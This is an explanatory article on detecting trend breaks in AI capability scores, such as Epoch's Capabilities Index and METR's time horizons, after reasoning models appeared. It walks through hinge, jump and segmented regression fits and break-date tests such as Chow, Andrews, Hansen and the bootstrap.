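# Detecting trend breaks in AI capability scores after a change in training methods

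## What a trend break is, and the score series in which it is sought

A trend break is a lasting change in the line that a series of measurements follows over time. Economists look for trend breaks in output and inflation, and climate scientists in temperature records. In AI forecasting, the measurements are the test scores of successive models, and the slope of the line is the pace of progress. Forecasts that extend the old line become inaccurate after a break.

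The subject became urgent after a new type of system, the reasoning model, appeared in late 2024 and scores rose sharply. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. People planning for future AI systems have to decide whether such a difference reflects a new pace or a run of unusually good releases.

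A capability score series lists the scores of successive models on one scale, in order of release date. It is hard to find a scale that lasts, because a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme, works only for models of middling ability relative to its problems. It can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100% (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*). Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years. In its data, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. By August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems, so neither test could have tracked progress over the whole 29 months.

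### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (41 by its count in mid-2026) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates a single score for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests.

Epoch AI gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and links them by an S-shaped curve:

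expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in Epoch's worked example have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different steepness. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% as a model's ECI increases from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range.

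Epoch's software estimates every C, D and α at once by fitting them to the observed table of scores. Models that took several of the same tests link those benchmarks to one another. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume any particular pace of progress, which matters when looking for trend breaks.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 140 or a slope of 8 points a year therefore means little in isolation. A change in slope from 8 to 15 points a year is still meaningful because, according to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This equal spacing depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one.

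Each score is also an estimate. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested the model. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, in the edition used for the report on faster progress. It scored 153.06 in the data that Epoch used in September 2026.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

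Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A task of 56 minutes asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours asks for a trading simulator to run 30 times faster. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each, and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

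chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's horizon, the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on measured human time.

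A model can have a one-hour horizon and still be unreliable at hour-long tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found lower success on "messier" tasks, those with unclear goals or poor feedback. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that a model can handle, and that the gap is widening. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If he is right, when the horizon series shows a break, the trend in useful work may not have broken too.

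Task suites also run out of tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite but reports that even this one has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

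Forecasters plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, partly because the values span a wide range. In METR's figures, as Epoch AI tabulates them, GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 289 minutes. On a linear axis tall enough to include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4 would sit at less than 2% of the height.

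A better reason to use a log scale is that it makes breaks easier to see. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate climbs ever more steeply on an ordinary axis, so every stretch looks like an acceleration over the last. On a log scale, steady doubling is a straight line, which bends only if the doubling time changes. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the horizons of models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), or about 1.7 doublings a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes logarithms of the horizon for the same purpose.

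ECI doesn't need this step because its scale is already meant to be even. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling roughly every seven months, and 15.5 points a year is one roughly every four.

### Keeping only the record-setters

Developers release many models that they never meant to be the best, such as small, cheap or free ones. A forecaster interested in the most capable systems can leave these out by using a frontier series, which includes the earliest model and each later model whose score beat every earlier score.

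Epoch's scores for late 2025 illustrate the rule. GPT-5 Pro entered the frontier series in October with a score of 150.33. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 in November, slightly too low to enter. Gemini 3 Pro entered five days later with 153.99. GPT-5.2 scored 152.03 in December, which was higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so it did not enter the series.

Keeping only frontier models discards most of the data. Epoch began with 149 models over four years and ended with 17 frontier points, so each point has a large influence on the trend. Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on which models it is compared with. For a later comparison, Epoch kept separate lists of records for 13 reasoning models and 10 other models, so a model could make the second list while trailing the best reasoning model by several points.

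### Three ways to leave a line

Suppose a new record-setter appears every six months and the scores have followed a line whose slope, or yearly rise, is 8 points. A model's residual is its observed score minus the value of the fitted line at that point, so a model that scores 105 when the line is at 104 has a residual of +1. Small positive and negative residuals are normal, because scores are estimates and some models are better than others.

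Suppose the model released at year 1.5 scores 116, and the trend line is at 112. The invented numbers below show three ways the series could continue.

| Year | Old line | Level shift | Slope change | Temporary deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 1.0 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 2.0 | 116 | 120 | 124 | 118 |
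| 2.5 | 120 | 124 | 132 | 120 |
| 3.0 | 124 | 128 | 140 | 124 |

Level shifts and slope changes are trend breaks, and a real series can show both at once. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope continues, so the residuals from the old line stay constant, at 4, 4, 4 and 4 from year 1.5 onwards. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the table, the slope doubles to 16 points a year from year 1.0, and the residuals grow from 4 to 8, 12 and 16. A temporary deviation is not a trend break, because the series returns to its old line, with residuals of 4, 2, 0 and 0.

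At year 1.5 all three columns show 116. No analysis of the scores up to that date can distinguish them, because they differ only in the scores of models released later. Measurement error makes the problem harder in real data. The interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score was almost 7 points wide, so error alone could produce an excess of 4 points.

### Reasoning models and the jump of late 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

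On OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before the change, scored 6%, according to Epoch's data. o1-preview scored 31% a month later, and the full o1 scored 73% in December. Kwa and colleagues also found a difference in behaviour when they read through failed attempts at METR's tasks. A GPT-4 model had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The comparison is loose because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

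The ECI record rose 10 points in seven months, from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December. At a pace of 8.3 points a year, it would have risen by fewer than 5. In January 2025, a forecaster could have read this rise as any of the three patterns in the table.

The same ambiguity arose in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a level shift, meaning a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR, which had access to those models, estimates that Anthropic's progress on its own index since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot reproduce this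 estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report.

### What the slope does to a deadline

Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of frontier AI have committed to letting measured capabilities determine which safeguards they need. For such a developer the slope is a deadline. Take a hypothetical danger level of ECI 185, a number invented for the example, and start from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025. The distance is 31 points. Epoch's two-part fit to the frontier series supplies the two candidate slopes, 8.3 points a year for the earlier period and 15.5 for the later one:

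- at the old slope, 31 / 8.3 ≈ 3.7 years, which means August 2029;
- at the new slope, 31 / 15.5 = 2.0 years, which means November 2027.

The starting score matters much less. Depending on where Gemini 3 Pro's true score lies in its interval, scores rising at the old slope would reach the danger level in 3.2 to 4.0 years. A level shift also matters less. A one-off jump of 5 points followed by the old slope would bring the date forward by about seven months however far away the danger level is, whereas the effect of a slope change grows with the distance. With only 10 points to go, the two slopes would give dates about seven months apart instead of 21.

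A forecaster can go wrong in two ways, and one is to miss a real break. For example, a system that protects a model's files from theft might take 18 months to build. A planner who relies on the old slope would start in February 2028 to finish in August 2029. If the new slope is correct, models will have reached the danger level three months before the work begins, and they will go without the safeguard for 21 months.

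The other error is to announce a break that did not happen. The planner then begins in May 2026 and finishes 21 months before anyone needs the result. In the meantime, the money and staff are unavailable for other protections, and the design suits the models of 2026 better than those of 2029. If the false alarm also leads the developer to hold back a release, the delay hurts its customers. Colleagues who remember the false alarm will be slower to act on the next alarm, which may be real.

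With the same scores, a forecaster can reduce false alarms only by detecting real breaks later. Announcing a break after a single high score catches every real one early, but also produces many false alarms. A forecaster who waits for two more years of releases will seldom be wrong but will often be late. How long to wait depends on what the warning is for. If a safeguard takes three months to build, the planner can wait for several more models, but if it takes two years and the new slope is real, the work had to start in November 2025.

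## Fitting a line that is allowed to bend or jump

The slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year come from fitting a straight line that can bend once but cannot jump. Allowing other kinds of change gives different slopes on the same scores. A forecaster has to decide what kind of change to allow before estimating when it happened.

### Five forms of the line

In the formulas below, y is a model's score (or the logarithm of its time horizon), t is its release date in years, and τ is the breakpoint. The simplest form is one straight line:

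y = a + bt

A straight line has two parameters, the starting level a and the slope b. It assumes that the pace of progress never changed, even if developers changed their training methods.

The hinge model adds a term that is zero up to the breakpoint and grows steadily after it:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. At τ the extra term is zero, so the two segments meet. The model has four parameters (a, b, c and τ), and using it means assuming that the pace changed on some date without any sudden jump in capability.

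A line with a jump assumes the reverse:

y = a + bt + d·J(t), where J(t) is 0 before τ and 1 from τ onwards

This is a level shift of d points, which would happen if a training method raised every later model's score by the same amount. The form also has four parameters.

Two unconnected lines allow both changes together:

y = a + bt + d·J(t) + c·max(0, t − τ)

This form has five parameters. Its last term is zero at the break, so d is the size of the jump. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that if the last term is c·t·J(t) instead, the jump at the break is d + cτ rather than d alone.

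The fifth form gives reasoning models one line and all other models another:

y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, and y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models

This form has four parameters and no τ, because which line applies depends on the kind of model. The two lines can cover the same period, as in the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. In that data, the non-reasoning records rise by 6 points a year and the reasoning records by 14. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points above the other. By late February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points. This form therefore includes both a level shift and a slope change. In Epoch AI's comparison, it predicted unseen scores best on three of four measures.

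The drawback is that someone has to classify the models. Epoch AI counts seven named models released up to February 2025 as reasoning models and all others from that period as non-reasoning. It treats every later model as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 the classification still depends on release date.

| Form | Parameters | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | The pace never changed |
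| Hinge | 4 | The pace changed, with no sudden gain |
| Line with a jump | 4 | A sudden gain (or loss), then the old pace |
| Two unconnected lines | 5 | Both the level and the pace may have changed |
| Separate lines by kind | 4 | Two kinds of model advance independently |

The names for these models vary between fields. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), who describe a software package for fitting them in *chngpt*, use "hinge" only for a line that is flat before the break. They call the hinge model as defined here "segmented", and the form with both a jump and a change of slope "stegmented".

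Counting parameters also understates how easily a jump can fit noise, because its date can be chosen to match the largest gap between neighbouring scores. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) derives the appropriate penalty for the AIC, which normally adds 2 for each parameter. The break date should add 2 if the lines meet and 6 if they jump, so a jump date counts as three ordinary parameters. The line with a jump therefore has the equivalent of six parameters, and the two unconnected lines have the equivalent of seven. The result holds for large samples and is only a rough guide for 17 scores. In British data on new COVID-19 infections, allowing the lines to meet led Nakajima and Ninomiya to conclude that some of the jumps in the discontinuous fit may not exist.

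### How the search finds the date

If the breakpoint is known, fitting a hinge is as easy as fitting a line. If it is unknown, no formula gives the answer directly, because the term max(0, t − τ) has a corner that defeats the usual calculus, as *MSR-CP* (2026), a study of rainfall in West Bengal, explains. The common solution is a grid search:

1. List many candidate dates for τ.
2. For the first candidate, work out max(0, t − τ) for every model. With τ fixed, this is just another column of numbers.
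3. Find the a, b and c that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares.
4. Write down that smallest sum, the residual sum of squares, and repeat for every other candidate.
5. Keep the date with the lowest residual sum of squares, along with its slopes.

Analysts exclude candidate values of τ near both ends of the series. If only one score lies beyond τ, the second segment can pass exactly through it, and its slope then depends on how that one release happened to score. An example in the manual of the statistics program EViews trims 15% of 103 observations, which keeps at least 15 in every segment. With 17 scores, the same percentage would keep only two or three per segment.

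Grid search tests every candidate break date, so it cannot miss a better one on the grid. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, notes that the search becomes slow with several breaks or a large dataset, and that it can make the slopes look too certain because their standard errors are calculated as if the break date had been known in advance.

His own method, in the R package "segmented", starts from a guessed break date and improves it. The software splits the data at that date and fits a line to each side without requiring the lines to meet. It then divides the gap between the lines at that date by the difference in their slopes, which gives the distance to the point where they cross. That point becomes the next guess.

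The slope-change column of the earlier table (100, 104, 108, 116, 124, 132, 140 at half-year steps) can illustrate one round. Suppose the first guess is year 1.4. At that date, the line through the first three scores reaches 111.2 and the line through the last four is at 114.4. The gap is 3.2 points and the slopes differ by 8 points a year, so the lines cross 3.2 / 8 = 0.4 years earlier, at year 1.0. One round finds the true breakpoint because the invented scores contain no noise. Real data need more rounds. In Muggeo's example on Down's syndrome and mothers' ages, the software started from a guess of 25 years and converged after five rounds to a break at 31.1, with a standard error of 0.7.

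The method can fail to converge. On one dataset of plant measurements, the residual sum of squares kept alternating between 0.108 and 0.109. The method can also stop at a date that fits better than nearby dates but worse than a distant one, so Muggeo recommends trying several starting guesses. If a large gap remains between the lines at the end, he considers the hinge itself questionable. Epoch AI used this package for the piecewise fits in its April 2026 report.

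Searching for several breaks requires a different shortcut. The one in Bai and Perron (2003), *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, relies on the fact that unconnected segments do not affect one another. A series of 17 scores contains only 153 runs of consecutive scores, so a computer can fit a line to each run once and store its residual sum of squares. The best division into three segments must be a final run plus the best two-segment division of the scores before it. The program can therefore build the answer from stored results, and the work grows with the square of the number of observations.

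The shortcut stops working if the lines have to meet, because each segment then depends on the one before. The software company Estima warns that the Bai–Perron method can handle a change in both level and slope, or in level alone, but not a hinge, where the line bends without a jump.

### The fit to the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fitted its hinge by grid search. The 17 record-setting models run from DeepMind's Gopher, released on 8 December 2021, to Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, in a dataset that extends to December 2025. The search tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, which leaves about two records beyond each end. The winner was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.337 points a year before it and 15.459 after it, a ratio of 1.85. With t in years from Gopher's release, the fitted line is approximately

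ECI = 110.0 + 8.3t + 7.1·max(0, t − 2.33)

For Gemini 3 Pro, at t = 3.95, the hinge gives 154.3, close to the actual score of 153.99. The hinge accounts for 96.5% of the variation in the 17 scores, only slightly more than the 94% a single straight line accounts for. It still fits better by AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters.

The search ranks possible break dates by their residual sum of squares, which is 138 for 8 April 2024, 154 for 19 August 2024, 155 for 8 December 2023 and 215 for 17 March 2023. A single line without a break gives 237. The search tried about four candidate break points per day, but this spacing is not a measure of how precisely the data determine the date.

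For that, Epoch AI used a bootstrap. It drew new datasets from the old one at random, allowing the same model to appear more than once, picked out the record-setters in each and ran the whole search again. Because the date could move every time, the resulting intervals include the uncertainty that a single grid search leaves out. The middle 90% of the results were:

| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
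|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The date is uncertain by 17 months, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 30% to more than threefold. The resampling changes which models are in the data but not their scores, so the intervals do not include the error in each score. That error is large at the start of the series. Gopher scored 104, with an interval from 82 to 110, and GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scored 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122.

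Epoch AI also had to correct its procedure. At first it moved the second line up or down to meet the first at the breakpoint, so the second line no longer fit its own points as well as it could. After criticism of this method, Epoch fitted both segments together, requiring them to meet, as the hinge formula does automatically. This changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the breakpoint from 9 to 8 April.

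A possible error in the data has a larger but still modest effect. The fit includes Gemini 1.5 Pro as a record of 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 data list two versions of that model, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with 132.7, so the high score probably belongs to the later version. That version did not set a record, because o1-mini had already scored higher. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024) replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro among the records, the best hinge moves to mid-May 2024, with slopes of 8.2 and 16.3.

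An earlier fit also placed the break in April 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two segments to frontier scores from the paper that introduced the index's method, and found slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 a year in that paper's original units, a ratio of 1.95. They described their detection method as ad hoc. The agreement is weak confirmation because both analyses use much the same models and benchmarks. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, a more independent source, with a break in October 2024.

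If reasoning models caused the change, the hinge's date is too early. It falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released on 12 September, and even the late end of the interval is 19 August. This may be because the real change included a jump, which a hinge cannot represent.

### When a hinge is fitted to a jump

Suppose a new model sets a record every three months, and scores rise by exactly 2 points per release, or 8 points a year. A new training method adds a one-time 5 points at the eighth release, but the true slope stays at 8 points a year throughout. The ten scores are then 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110, 112, 119, 121 and 123.

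The best hinge for these scores bends at year 1.25. It has a slope of 8 points a year before the bend and 14 after it. It passes exactly through the first six scores and misses the last four by small amounts:

| Year | Score | Best hinge | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 110 | 110.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.50 | 112 | 113.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.75 | 119 | 117.0 | +2.0 |
| 2.00 | 121 | 120.5 | +0.5 |
| 2.25 | 123 | 124.0 | −1.0 |

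The hinge can't jump 7 points between two releases, so it starts to rise early and stays steep afterwards. The fitted break falls three to six months before the jump, and the fit shows a 75% speed-up that never happened. Its forecast for a year after the last release is 138, but the series will reach 131. An analyst can't detect the error from the residuals, which are no larger than ordinary noise in real scores, or from the gap monitored in Muggeo's method, which is zero because the two lines meet exactly at the bend. A line with a jump has the same number of parameters and fits all ten scores perfectly, but an analyst has to try it to find this out.

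The direction of the error depends on when the jump occurs. If the same 5-point jump had come after three releases instead of seven, the best-fitting hinge would have shown a slowdown from 14 points a year to 8. A jump looks like an acceleration when it is recent, with a long history before it and few releases after it, which is also when forecasters are most likely to be asked whether progress has accelerated.

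Fong and colleagues say it is especially hard to tell whether a jump occurs at the break. They recommend fitting the form with both a jump and a slope change and then testing whether the jump is zero, which takes a lot of data. In their simulations with 250 yes-or-no outcomes and an explanatory variable with a standard deviation of 1.6, the middle half of the estimated breakpoints spanned 1.00 units for the hinge and 1.47 for the combined form. Each numerical score carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but the ECI frontier has only 17 scores.

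Even so, it is worth fitting the other forms to those 17 scores, because the slopes turn out to depend heavily on whether the lines must meet:

| Form | Break | Slope before | Slope after | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | none | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| Hinge | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| Jump, confined to late 2024 | September to December 2024 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 147 |
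| Jump, any date | March 2023 to February 2024 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 89 |
| Two unconnected lines | March 2023 to February 2024 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87 |

The third row describes a single jump of about 7 points between o1-mini and o1, with no change in the yearly rate of improvement. This fits nearly as well as the hinge, so the records up to November 2025 hardly distinguish a bend in the spring from a jump in the autumn. Later releases do distinguish them. After a pure jump, scores should have gone back to rising by about 9 points a year, but according to Epoch AI, the reasoning models' records have risen by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. A jump may therefore explain part of the change, but not all of it.

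The last two rows weaken the case for the hinge, because they fit much better and show almost no change of slope. In both, the break falls in the long interval between GPT-4 and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, with a downward jump of about 16 points. A record cannot fall, so the jump represents a stall. The record rose by 21.8 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4, then by 1.5 points in the next 13 months, to April 2024. The hinge's old slope of 8.3 is an average over the rapid climb and the stall, and does not match the pace of progress in either period.

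There are good reasons to distrust the rapid climb. Four of its five records fall within the first 14 weeks of the data and have the wide intervals already described. Gopher counts as a record only because the series begins with it, and Google's GLaM beat it by 5 points five days later. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023 and reports that excluding them does not substantially change its conclusions. But without those scores, the estimate of the old pace depends mainly on the lull after GPT-4, and the non-reasoning line, which starts at GPT-4, has a slope of only 6.

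The recent pace is therefore much better established than the earlier one. The hinge, the two unconnected lines and the separate line for reasoning models all give a recent pace of between 14 and 16 points a year. Estimates of the pace before the break range from 6 to almost 15, depending on which early models are included and whether the lines must meet, so the estimated speed-up varies too.

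## Testing a break whose date was picked from the data

Letting the ECI line bend cut the residual sum of squares from 237 to 138. Some cut was almost certain even without a real break, because a bend of zero gives the straight line, and noise nearly always makes some other bend fit better. A test for a trend break therefore compares the actual cut with the cuts that noise alone would produce in a series without a break. Those cuts are much larger when the analyst searches the scores for the date that fits best.

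### When the date is fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, fits a second model with a break at the chosen date, and calculates

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q) / (RSS₂ / (n − k))

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the residual sums of squares without and with the break. The break adds q coefficients, the model with the break has k coefficients, and n is the number of scores. The numerator is the reduction in the residual sum of squares per added coefficient. The denominator is the residual sum of squares that remains with the break, divided by the n − k degrees of freedom. If there is no break, both estimate the same noise variance, and F is usually near 1.

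Chow's version fits two unconnected lines, which adds two parameters (q = 2) for a total of four (k = 4). A hinge at a fixed date adds only one slope, so q = 1 and k = 3. With 17 scores, the 5% critical value of F is 3.81 for the unconnected lines (2 and 13 degrees of freedom) and 4.60 for the hinge (1 and 14). Noise alone produces a larger F in one series out of 20, provided the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed with equal variance.

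An analyst might choose 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released, because of how those models were trained. Fitting a hinge at that date to Epoch's 17 record scores leaves a residual sum of squares of 159 and gives F = 6.9. The p-value, the chance of an F at least this large if there is no break, is 0.02. Fitting two unconnected lines gives F = 5.1 and almost the same p-value. Their slopes are 8.3 points a year before the date and 13.5 after it, with an upward jump of nearly 5 points between them.

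Both versions reject the single line at the 5% level but not at 1%. The test requires a date chosen independently of the scores, and September 2024 does not quite qualify, because anyone who picks it today already knows that scores rose sharply that autumn.

### What a search does to the critical value

The best-fitting hinge bends on 8 April 2024 and has F = 10.0. The ordinary F table gives a p-value of 0.007, but that value applies to a single date chosen before looking at the data. Epoch AI's search tried 5,000 dates and kept the best-fitting one. Even in a series without a break, noise makes some dates fit better than others, so choosing the best one inflates F and makes the p-value of 0.007 too low.

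Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts use the largest statistic over all candidate dates. The sup-F test (short for "supremum") does this and compares the result with critical values that allow for the search. For decades nobody had a general table of those values. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains the difficulty. The break date is a parameter only of the model with a break, so if there is no break, the estimate has no true date to converge to and the usual large-sample theory fails.

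Andrews derived the distribution that applies instead. The values below are for a break that changes one coefficient. They come from the corrected table in Andrews (2003), a corrigendum under the same title.

| Part of the series searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 50% | 6.35 | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
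| Middle 80% | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Searching the middle 80% of the data for a break, as Epoch did, raises the 5% critical value from about 3.8 to 9.1. Widening the search to 90% raises it only slightly more, because neighbouring dates divide the data in almost the same way. Andrews obtained these values from 100,000 simulations. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, computed them directly and found slightly higher values for the middle 80%: 7.74 at the 10% level, 9.32 at the 5% level and 12.87 at the 1% level.

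If the break changes two coefficients, the statistic to compare with the tabulated critical value is twice F. The 5% critical value for a search over the middle 80% of the sample is 12.17, so F has to exceed about 6.1.

### Why a hinge in a time trend needs its own test

At each candidate date, the large-sample statistic behind Andrews's one-coefficient values behaves like

B(r)² / (r(1 − r))

where r is the fraction of the data before the date and B(r) is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. The formula holds if every stretch of the series carries the same amount of information about the coefficient. A time trend breaks this condition because calendar time keeps growing. A hinge breaks it again, since the column max(0, t − τ) changes shape whenever the candidate date τ moves.

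Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, developed a test for the hinge itself. Its statistic is

T = n(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / RSS₂

where RSS₂ belongs to the best hinge. The critical values depend on the data, so no general table can exist, and Hansen simulates them for each dataset.

Hansen's example is the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes some threshold. In 218 years of American data, the best-fitting hinge bends at a debt of 44% of GDP, with T = 5.66. The p-value would be about 0.017 if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Hansen's simulation, which repeats the search for a threshold in every run, gives 0.15, so the evidence is inconclusive. Hansen also found that the test would detect a change in slope as large as the estimated one about 70% of the time. It could therefore miss a real bend, and the p-value of 0.15 doesn't prove that the line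 is straight.

Hansen's test has two limits when applied to capability scores. Its theory assumes a stationary explanatory variable, one without a lasting drift, but calendar time always increases. The test still gave false positives 10.6% of the time at a nominal 10% in simulations with the strongly persistent American debt figures. That is encouraging, but the test still needs to be checked on the release dates in question. Hansen also assumes that the lines meet, and knew of no way to test this. *Robust Inference and Testing of Continuity in Threshold Regression Models* (2017) later proposed two tests that distinguish a bend from a jump.

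There is another route, which needs no simulation. Robert Davies showed in work published from 1977 onwards how to put an upper limit on the p-value after a search. For a hinge in 17 scores with independent, equally large normal errors, a small-sample version of the limit is

p ≤ p₀ + (L / π) · (1 + F/14)^(−6.5)

Here p₀ is the ordinary p-value for a fixed date, and L measures how much the search can vary the model. For each candidate date, the hinge is a column of 17 numbers, one per record. Once the part that a straight line explains is removed, the column defines a direction in space, which turns as the date moves. L is the total angle it turns through, in radians. For the release dates of Epoch's 17 records, searched over the middle 80%, L is about 3.66, or 210 degrees. The search can therefore vary the model much less than the number of dates searched, 5,000, suggests.

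If an analyst searches for the best hinge on these dates and then wrongly uses the Chow critical value of 4.60, the limit puts the false positive rate at up to 23% instead of 5%. Reducing it to 5% requires a critical value of about 9.4.

Andrews's 9.1 is close to this by coincidence. In a large sample with evenly spaced dates, the same method gives a 5% critical value of about 6.8 for a hinge. Moving a hinge by a month hardly changes the fitted line, whereas moving a jump past a model shifts that model from one group to the other. Searching over hinge dates therefore amounts to fewer separate tests, so noise is less likely to produce a large statistic. With only 17 scores, the size of the noise is uncertain, which pushes the critical value back up.

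### Simulating series that have no break

A simulated-null bootstrap works for any form of break and any set of dates. The analyst simulates many series under the null, the assumption that there is no break. The analyst then runs the same date search on each series and counts how often it finds a break at least as convincing as the one in the real data.

1. Fit one straight line to the real scores. Keep its fitted values and its residuals.
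2. Search for the best break in the real scores and store its F.
3. Make an artificial series on the same release dates by adding random noise to the fitted values of the straight line. Either draw the noise from the 17 residuals, with replacement, or multiply each model's own residual by a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Run the entire search on the artificial series, with the same candidate dates and the same form of break. Store the largest F.
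5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one. The critical value for the 5% level is the F that only 5% of the artificial series exceed.

The most common mistake would be to keep the real break date in step 4. Each artificial series then has only one chance to show a break, while the real series had 5,000, so the p-value is too small.

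Hansen uses the second kind of noise in step 3. It keeps large errors where the real residuals are large, which suits the ECI because its earliest scores are the least certain. Drawing from all 17 residuals instead spreads large errors evenly over the series. Both methods treat errors as unrelated from one model to the next, so they detect too many breaks if errors persist. The analyst doesn't need to know the overall size of the noise, because F is a ratio and the size cancels out. Hansen puts the accuracy of the p-value at about 0.006 with 10,000 repetitions, which took an office computer less than a minute.

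Every score in a frontier series is a record, so the errors are not ordinary noise around a line. A more faithful simulation would generate scores for all 149 models and select the records again in each run.

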